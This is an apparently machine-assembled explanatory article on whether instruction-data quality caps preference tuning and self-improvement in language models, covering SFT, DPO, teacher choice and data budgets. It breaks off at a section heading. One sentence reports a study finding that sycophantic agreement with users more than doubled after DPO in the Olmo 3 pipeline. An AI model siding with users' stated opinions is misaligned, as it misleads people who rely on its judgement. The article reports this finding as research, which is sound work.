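# Instruction data quality as a limit on preference tuning and self-improvement in language models

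## How chat models are trained in stages, and what a ceiling would mean

A chat model is a language model trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers build one in stages. First they pretrain a neural network on a very large body of text, so that it can predict how a passage continues. Then they use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the network to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning usually follows, using comparisons between answers to make the preferred ones more likely relative to the rejected ones. Many current models then go through reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards, where a program tests whether each answer is correct.

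For early chat models, people wrote the example answers. Today a stronger model often writes them, and sometimes the model being trained does. If those answers are mediocre, it is not clear whether later training stages can make up for it. The same uncertainty applies to self-improvement, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model repeatedly improving its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. This definition allows teacher models and automatic judges in the process, so a gain that counts as self-improvement may still have come from a stronger model.

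### One training example from each stage

A pretraining example is a stretch of text. At every position the network outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the result an objective mismatch, because the network captures the statistics of language whereas a user has a specific goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. The chat model Tülu 3 405B names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

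Training in stages became standard with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each supervised fine-tuning (SFT) example consists of a prompt and one answer. One illustrative prompt in the paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A contractor would write a good answer, and the model would train on the pair. The SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts.

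A preference example adds a second answer and a label marking the better one. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a numerical score. They then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train InstructGPT to produce answers that score higher.

With checkable rewards, each training example pairs a prompt with a way to test the answer, such as a word problem with the number that solves it, but includes no worked solution to copy. The model generates several solutions, a program compares each final number with the stored one, and training raises the probability of the solutions that passed. The recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses problems from two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH, and instructions whose constraints a program can verify.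 The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports choosing this method because every prompt in the set had an unambiguous check, which avoided the noise of a reward model.

In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that models learn form from SFT, taste from preference tuning and judgement from checkable rewards. Training datasets have grown a good deal since InstructGPT. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list about 2.27 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference prompts and roughly 100,000 RL prompts for the 7-billion-parameter thinking version of Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

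The order of the stages varies. Lambert describes DeepSeek R1 as alternating SFT and RL twice. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a round of SFT after RL to close gaps found in evaluations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe training several specialist models with SFT and RL, then merging their skills by on-policy distillation, in which a student generates answers and learns from its teachers' probabilities on them. This method replaced a mixed RL stage in DeepSeek-V4 and was used to merge twelve specialists into one model in Solar Open 2.

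Because each stage starts from the output of the one before, a single training run cannot show which stage produced a given effect. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five training paths, including SFT alone, SFT followed by preference tuning, and the same stages in different orders. Few studies of ceilings have the budget for this, so it is worth checking which stages the comparison model had already gone through.

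### The losses

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns the answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts with their example answers and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. It contains no term for quality, so a careless answer counts in the average exactly as an excellent one does.

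Preference tuning needs a link between quality and choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. The function $r$ scores how good each answer is, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

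In the InstructGPT recipe, developers fit $r$ to the comparisons and then use RL to raise the score, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model. This frozen copy is the reference model. The penalty keeps training in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the exact solution of that penalised problem to remove the reward model altogether. Their method, DPO, works with the ratio

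$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_p}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $\beta\log\rho(y)$ replaces the score $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula.

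At the first step both ratios equal 1, so every pair contributes the same loss, $\log 2$. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

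### Who writes the answers, and who compares them

The teacher is the person or model that wrote the SFT answers. The judge is the person or model that compares or scores answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) calls a judge that labels training data a "critic" and one that scores the finished model an "evaluator". In its experiments, GPT-4 served as teacher, critic and evaluator.

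When people write the training examples, as they did for InstructGPT, preference tuning may be able to improve a model well beyond those examples. Sharma and colleagues conjecture that human comparisons add so much after human-written SFT because contractors who write at scale have little incentive to produce detailed answers, and may not know enough to do so, but prefer such answers when they see them.

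The second source is a stronger model, and training on its outputs is a form of distillation. Much of Olmo 3's SFT data was produced this way. Ettinger and colleagues took many of the math and coding solutions from QwQ-32B and generated the replies to chat and safety prompts with DeepSeek R1.

A model can also be trained on its own outputs. According to Lambert, in one step of the DeepSeek R1 recipe, the developers sampled answers from a partly trained checkpoint, filtered them, and built an SFT dataset of about 800,000 samples. Such data is self-generated, but the filter adds information about which answers are good.

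The answers in preference pairs can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained at its current stage, or they can come from other models. Tülu 3's recipe used about a million on-policy comparisons, by Lambert's count. For Olmo 3's thinking models, Ettinger and colleagues instead took each chosen answer from Qwen 3 32B and each rejected one from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. On-policy pairs include mistakes the model actually makes, while pairs from other models can include answers better than any it would have produced.

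### Four claims that share the word "ceiling"

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes SFT as setting the floor on which RL builds. A ceiling would be a level that further training of the same kind does not pass. Whether SFT also sets a ceiling depends on which of four claims is meant.

One possible ceiling is that a model trained by imitation cannot do better than its examples. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the teacher's, so more data from one teacher brings the student closer to that teacher but not past it. The limit is set by the answers that remain after filtering, so if developers discard a teacher's wrong answers, the student can end up better than the teacher's average. Ettinger and colleagues found something close to an imitation ceiling when further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen 3 32B made their model worse, which they read as "approaching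 saturation on learning from imitation". The same kind of traces became useful again once the team paired them with worse answers for preference tuning, so the ceiling on imitation did not limit the next stage.

Another claim is that preference tuning is limited by coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to good answers, because tuning on a model's own samples cannot reinforce an answer the model almost never produces. Sharma and colleagues built a toy problem with 100 possible answers, in which a weak student's answers centred on the 40th percentile of quality and a teacher's on the 80th. They drew 500,000 pairs from the student and labelled them by true quality. Preference tuning on these pairs improved the student, but a model trained to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's answers had a higher expected reward, because the student's pairs contained hardly any good answers to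 reinforce. This result depends on the size of the assumed gap between student and teacher. Sharma and colleagues note that preference tuning might do better than imitation if the student's samples included some answers above the teacher's level.

The same difficulty is starker with checkable rewards. If every sampled solution to a problem fails, all receive the same reward and the problem supplies no gradient, so Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups from training. Coverage is usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will almost always go unsolved at $k=1$, but at $k=100$ the chance of a success is 63%. With enough samples, RL can therefore get a gradient from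 such a problem. Since language models give nearly every answer some tiny probability, a coverage ceiling in practice depends on how many samples the developers can draw.

How much this ceiling limits large training runs is still disputed. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which the pretrained model sets most of the final model's potential and later training draws it out. But Lambert expects this view to hold only for lighter training recipes, not for the compute-intensive training of frontier models.

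The self-play ceiling applies to methods that use a fixed dataset's answers as the chosen ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. As the model improves, its answers become more like the dataset's. Training raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, but once both have the same distribution and the current model serves as the reference, these effects cancel on average. The model then stops improving at the level of the dataset, no matter how capable the underlying network is.

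Other loops have no fixed dataset to match. The model writes both answers and a judge picks one. These loops stop when the judge can no longer tell the answers apart, because a judge that guesses picks each answer half the time and the pushes again cancel. How soon that happens depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. On the harder pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), where one answer is correct and the other is not, a judge built on GPT-4o scored between about 51% and 75% depending on the subject, where chance is 50%. Today's judges are stronger than GPT-4o, and a better judge raises this kind of ceiling without any change to the SFT data.

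### How studies measure improvement

Much of the evidence on these claims comes from language models used as judges. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Sharma and colleagues used an instruction-tuned GPT-3 as the baseline. They point out that the win rate measures how well a model fits the judge's preferences. A model whose training used the same judge therefore has an advantage.

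AlpacaEval's best-known bias favours long answers, so a developer can raise a model's win rate by making its output longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) summarises. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and evaluators then use it to estimate the win rate with the effect of length removed. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. Corrected and uncorrected win rates are not comparable.

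MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations that a model judge grades out of ten, so its scores also depend on the judge's preferences. Lambert warns that a few thousand SFT examples can raise scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench without a matching gain on harder tasks. An apparent ceiling on these benchmarks, or an apparent escape from one, may therefore reflect only chat style.

Averages over capability benchmarks avoid some of this, since programs score most of the mathematics, coding and knowledge questions against known answers. But an average can hide gains on some benchmarks and losses on others. Between SFT and DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 thinking model rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and from 43.9 to 50.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH and from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

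Most of the evidence on ceilings concerns helpfulness and skill, with much less on safety. Safety is often reported as a single average. In the Olmo 3 model just mentioned, that average rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RL. Such an average can miss particular harms. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models side with a user's stated opinion, and found that in the Olmo 3 7B pipeline the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RL.

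## What instruction data teaches, and whether the difference survives preference tuning

Paying people to write example answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is slow and expensive. Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, used a language model to do most of the writing. The model was shown a few tasks at a time from a small human-written set, wrote similar instructions and answers, and was then trained on them. Alpaca, a Stanford project from 2023, used the same method but had a stronger OpenAI model write its 52,000 examples, then trained Meta's LLaMA on them. In early tests, models of this kind scored close to ChatGPT, and many people in the industry concluded that proprietary models would soon have no advantage. In May 2023, two papers examined what such training teaches.

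### Two results from 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how few examples a chat model needs. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and wrote another 200. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

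Zhou and colleagues read this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and skill in pretraining and later training teaches it which style and format to use. If so, poor SFT data could hide what a model knows but hardly limit that knowledge.

Smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading answers from 1 to 6, suggested that the quality and variety of the data matter more than the amount. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source made no difference. In the main LIMA run, the SFT loss on held-out answers rose as training continued, but so did the grades for the model's own answers. Because the loss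 was a poor guide to quality, the team chose checkpoints by hand.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested imitation on a larger scale. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from the web. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and factual recall, the imitation models scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

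The clearest case is Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31 and the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20. After training on the broad mix of conversations, the base model scored 15, but after training on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the benchmark's style, it scored 27. Imitation therefore worked when the data covered the task. The broad mix mostly taught style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, about as often as a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

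Both papers conclude that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability. However, Gudibande and colleagues found that style had misled crowd workers, which weakens the main evidence for LIMA because it also relies on crowd workers' preferences. LIMA's results show that 1,000 examples can teach a model to answer in a way people like, but they provide much less evidence about whether 1,000 are enough for mathematics or code.

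Later work suggests they are not. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites earlier research in which performance kept rising with more SFT data along a power law, so each further gain took many more examples than the last. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on three modern datasets of 0.8 to 1.1 million examples each, which contain a great deal of mathematics and code. Its score rose from 51 to between 74 and 75 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 35 to between 55 and 59 on the coding test HumanEval. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score fell slightly, from 65 to between 63 and 64.

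This fits the 2023 pattern, in which models improve on tasks that the data covers heavily and gain little general knowledge. Benchmark scores cannot show how much of the improvement in mathematics was new skill and how much was skill the base model already had but did not use reliably.

### What "quality" covers

The experiments vary at least five properties that developers often group together as "data quality": the correctness of the answers, the difficulty of the tasks, the variety of the prompts, the style of the answers, and how well the answers fit the student model.

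The cleanest test of answer quality keeps the teacher and the prompts fixed. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers per instruction from one teacher, Gemma-2-9b-it, and scored them with a reward model. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 13.9 on two chat benchmarks when trained on the best-scoring answers and 12.0 when trained on the worst. The difference is modest, perhaps because even the worst of five answers from a good teacher is usually acceptable.

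Selecting strictly for quality can also reduce variety. Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label the prompts and answers in two large public datasets, Tulu (the SFT data for Tülu 3) and SmolTalk. In a trial on a tenth of the data, they kept only the samples with the best labels. The share of information-seeking prompts fell to 12%, compared with 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk, and training on the selected data gave worse results than training on the unfiltered SmolTalk sample. Adding back about 3,000 samples from the depleted categories raised the GSM8K score from 66.6 to 69.5 and HumanEval from 48.8 to 51.2, though the average over all benchmarks stayed slightly below SmolTalk's.

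The labels depend on which model assigns them. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which the team also tried as a labeller, marked far more prompts "excellent" than Llama did. Difficulty labels had almost no correlation with the labels for prompt and answer quality.

Instead of filtering out poor examples, Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, changed the SFT loss so that they count for less. Their method multiplies each example's gradient by

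$$\tau = \frac{q}{q+p},$$

where $p$ is the typical probability per token that the model in training gives to the example answer, and $q$ is the corresponding average for several existing chat models. If both are 0.5, the weight is one half. If the chat models find the answer unlikely, with $q = 0.1$, the weight drops to one sixth.

With Llama 3 8B, this weighting raised the average benchmark score by 2.2 points on OpenHermes, where the chat models' probabilities varied widely, but by only 0.2 points on UltraChat, where they varied less. Developers can therefore recover part of the performance lost by training on a mixed dataset without collecting new answers. However, the weight measures how typical an answer is of existing chat models, so it could also give too little weight to correct but unusual answers.

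### Why a stronger teacher can be worse for a small student

The strongest available teacher is not always the best choice, because the quality of instruction data does not depend on the answers alone. Xu and colleagues had 20 teachers answer the same instructions and trained five students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the results. Within a model family, the larger teacher often produced the weaker student. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b-it for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than the 405B version.

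GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers compared for one 4-billion-parameter student. The student scored 5.7 with GPT-4's answers and 16.2 with Qwen2.5-72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the GPT judges rated GPT-4's answers lower because they were shorter. Length probably does not explain the whole gap, which was just as wide on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval (6.6% against 19.2%).

Their broader explanation is compatibility, which they measure by the untrained student's average loss on a teacher's answers. A high loss means the answers are very unlike what the student would write. A teacher's reward score, discounted for poor compatibility, predicted the best teacher more accurately than almost any other measure they tried. Students also tended to do well with teachers from their own model family.

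The evidence from Xu and colleagues comes from chat benchmarks scored by model judges, so it could partly reflect the judges' taste. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar pattern on mathematics problems with known answers. They trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 problems and averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks. They compared long, reflective reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B, and solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, with those from a small one, Qwen2.5-3B. The results for the Qwen students were as follows.

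| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long reasoning hurt students of up to 3 billion parameters and helped larger ones, by almost 14 points at 32 billion. The result for teacher size is weaker, because only the half-billion-parameter student clearly did better with the small teacher. One of the five benchmarks, AIME, has just 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by about 0.7 points, which is as large as several of the gaps among the small students.

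Training on long reasoning hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than it hurt the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues conjecture that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher's steps. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one part long reasoning to four parts short, better than with either alone.

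It is therefore only weak evidence of a ceiling when a student model doesn't improve with a better teacher, because the same answers might work well for a larger student or in a different data mixture. Both of these studies stopped at SFT, whereas Sharma and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as teachers continued into preference tuning.

### Does a better SFT set still give a better model after DPO?

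Testing directly whether differences between SFT sets survive preference tuning requires training one base model on each set and then tuning every version on the same preference data in the same way. Djuhera and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, comparing Tulu, SmolTalk and TuluTalk, their own selection from the other two. TuluTalk has 808,000 samples and is 14% smaller than Tulu. They then ran DPO on all three models with the Tülu 3 preference mixture and the same settings.

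| Benchmark | Tulu, SFT | SmolTalk, SFT | TuluTalk, SFT | Tulu, DPO | SmolTalk, DPO | TuluTalk, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 | 51.89 | 52.96 | 53.08 |
| MMLU | 62.90 | 62.88 | 63.91 | 62.09 | 63.30 | 62.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.41 | 55.74 | 53.16 | 56.28 | 62.45 | 61.67 |
| IFEval | 74.09 | 74.51 | 74.84 | 80.51 | 79.16 | 81.51 |
| GSM8K | 74.37 | 74.75 | 74.84 | 69.45 | 75.74 | 74.75 |
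| MATH | 12.31 | 10.42 | 11.96 | 20.85 | 12.61 | 13.52 |
| HumanEval | 58.54 | 54.51 | 56.49 | 56.10 | 54.15 | 55.66 |

The three models ranked in the same order by average score after DPO, which added about 1.5 points to each. TuluTalk's lead over Tulu fell from 1.30 points to 1.19, and its lead over SmolTalk fell from 0.24 to 0.12. The table has one score per cell and no error bars, so the lead over SmolTalk may well be noise. After DPO, TuluTalk scored highest on only three of the 14 benchmarks, while SmolTalk scored highest on seven.

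Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent than the average. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, DPO narrowed the gap between Tulu and SmolTalk from 9.3 points to 6.2. On MATH, it widened Tulu's lead over SmolTalk from 1.9 points to 8.2. On GSM8K, the three models were within half a point of each other after SFT, but Tulu was about five points behind after DPO. So SFT scores did not always predict DPO's effect, even when the models had similar scores. The preference mixture may have affected these results. Lambert and colleagues built it for models trained on Tulu, partly from on-policy answers, so it probably suited the Tulu model best, yet that model still had the lowest average.

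A difference that persists shows that the final model depends on its SFT data. It does not show a ceiling. Write $F(S,P)$ for the final score after SFT on dataset $S$ and preference tuning on data $P$. Djuhera and colleagues found that $F(S_1,P) > F(S_2,P)$ for one particular $P$. For the weaker SFT set to impose a lower ceiling, the inequality would have to hold between the best results each set allows:

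$$\max_P F(S_2,P) < \max_P F(S_1,P).$$

Testing that would require training on increasing amounts of data from many preference datasets and checking whether the scores converge. The existing results already rule out the simplest version of the limit, in which preference tuning cannot take a model past the best SFT result. The Tulu model scored 51.89 after DPO, higher than any of the three models after SFT alone.

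The choice of $P$ matters. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports the converse experiment, in which five preference datasets were applied to models that shared one SFT mix. A code preference set mainly improved coding scores, and helped less with mathematics, reasoning and instruction following than three general-purpose sets did. A different preference set might therefore have changed the order of Tulu, SmolTalk and TuluTalk. The result also may not extend to RL with checkable rewards, where the model with the best SFT score may not be the best starting point.

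No 2026 study appears to have repeated the design with more SFT sets. The nearest evidence compares the gains from SFT and preference tuning. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), several teams built their own SFT and preference data, and evaluators compared the resulting models on each team's own prompts and on those of the other teams. One team's SFT model beat the base model on 64% of the team's own prompts and lost on 2%. After DPO, the model beat the SFT model in 12% of comparisons and lost in 10%, with the rest ties or joint failures. DPO helped a second team more, with its DPO model beating its SFT model on 40% of the other teams' prompts and losing on 22%. The gain from preference tuning can evidently vary a good deal from one pair of datasets to another.

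### How much SFT does preference tuning need?

Raghavendra and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget of annotated examples between SFT answers and preference pairs. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. They trained and tested models separately on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. In the main experiments, the SFT share of the budget was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or zero.

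Below about 1,000 examples, using only SFT data worked best. With more examples, the best split moved towards preference data, often reaching three preference pairs for every SFT answer. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share (1,250 SFT answers and 3,750 pairs) did as well as 20,000 with a 75% share (15,000 SFT answers and 5,000 pairs). The additional 13,750 SFT answers therefore made almost no difference to final performance on those tasks.

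Skipping SFT hurt results, especially in mathematics, where DPO applied directly to the base model brought only modest gains even with 10,000 examples. Using a tenth of the budget or less for SFT before DPO improved GSM8K results by 15 to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues call the weak performance without SFT the cold-start problem, and they read 50 answers from each model to find the cause. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. DPO alone encouraged some reasoning but did not teach the required format, whereas a little SFT did.

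They attribute this to the reference-model penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier behavior of giving short replies. Weakening the penalty improved the mathematics scores slightly, as expected if the penalty is the cause. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) supports the finding, since DPO without SFT often failed to beat SFT alone in its experiments. ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in one loss, depended less on a separate SFT stage.

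Prices strengthen the case for preference data. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o and paid about $0.0023 for each SFT answer and $0.0011 for each preference label. For human work, they cite estimates that an SFT answer costs one to two times as much as a comparison. At these prices, SFT data was the better purchase only for small budgets.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) later gave the small-budget result some support. In that study, a small model learned to write sonnets from 131 examples. Its score on a measure of textual overlap was near 42, and DPO with 65 or 97 preference pairs raised it by less than 0.3 points. DPO with 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts did not raise it at all.

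These experiments vary the amount of SFT data but not the quality of the answers, so they cannot show how well a small SFT set of poor answers would work. They suggest that for familiar tasks, SFT mainly has to establish a format that preference tuning can work with, but this may not hold for unfamiliar tasks. *From SFT to RL* (2026) studies the detection of security flaws in code, where the model has to tell vulnerable code from its patched version. More passes over the SFT data steadily improved results after both DPO and ORPO, and DPO depended more on the extra training. A base model may have little skill at this task, in which case SFT has to teach the skill as well as the format.

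## Why the starting model constrains preference tuning: the mathematics

Raghavendra and colleagues blamed the reference-model penalty for the weak results of DPO without SFT. The penalty also makes it possible to calculate how much a weak SFT model limits the tuned one. The limit depends on the penalty's strength, the number of answers developers can sample, and the accuracy of the scores.

### The objective and its solution

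Take a single prompt, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to answer $y$. Preference tuning looks for a new model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first term is the new model's average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is zero when the two models match, and it grows as the new model assigns more probability to answers that the reference model rarely gave. The divergence is measured in nats, and $\beta$ is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat.

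Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the exact solution to this problem. To find it, multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, then divide by the total, $Z$, so that the new probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

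$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Now put this expression in place of $r(y)$ in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. DPO uses the rearranged formula for $r$. For two answers to the same prompt, $\beta\log Z$ is the same and cancels in the difference in reward, so DPO doesn't need to compute it.

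An answer with reference probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward. For any two other answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A rare answer therefore needs a large reward advantage or a small $\beta$ to overtake a common one. If the starting model is 299 times less likely to give it than another answer, its reward must be higher by $\beta\log 299$, or about $5.7\beta$, for the two to be equally likely after tuning.

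### A worked example

Suppose a model can give a poor, a fair or an excellent answer, with rewards $r$ of 0, 1 and 3. After SFT on mediocre data, it gives these answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. With $\beta=1$, multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives 0.70, $0.299e\approx0.81$ and $0.001e^3\approx0.020$. These add up to 1.53, so the probability of the excellent answer after preference tuning is $0.020/1.53\approx0.013$. The table also shows the result for a smaller $\beta$ and for better SFT data.

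| Probabilities after SFT (poor, fair, excellent) | $\beta$ | Poor, tuned | Fair, tuned | Excellent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.299, 0.001 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.013 |
| 0.70, 0.299, 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The better SFT data turns some fair answers into excellent ones but leaves the share of poor answers unchanged. Before tuning, the two models' average rewards are close, at 0.30 and 0.40. After tuning with $\beta=1$, they are 0.57 and 1.55. Models with similar average SFT scores can differ in how often they give their best answers, and tuning amplifies that difference. Djuhera and colleagues found that the gap on MATH widened after DPO, but the gap in overall averages did not.

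The KL divergence explains the result. A model that always gave the excellent answer would be $-\log 0.001\approx6.9$ nats from the first SFT model but only 3.0 nats from the second. At $\beta=1$, moving that far from the first model would incur a penalty of 6.9 points, more than the three points the answer is worth.

The formula describes the exact optimum, but training has to find it from samples. If a model gives the excellent answer with probability 0.001, a batch of 16 samples has about a 1.6% chance of containing it. If the probability is 0.05, the chance is 56%. Sampling one pair of answers for each of 10,000 prompts would yield about 20 pairs with an excellent answer at the lower probability and 975 at the higher one. Sharma and colleagues' toy simulation, which used a weak student and a strong teacher, had the same shortage of excellent samples.

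### Why developers cannot simply lower $\beta$

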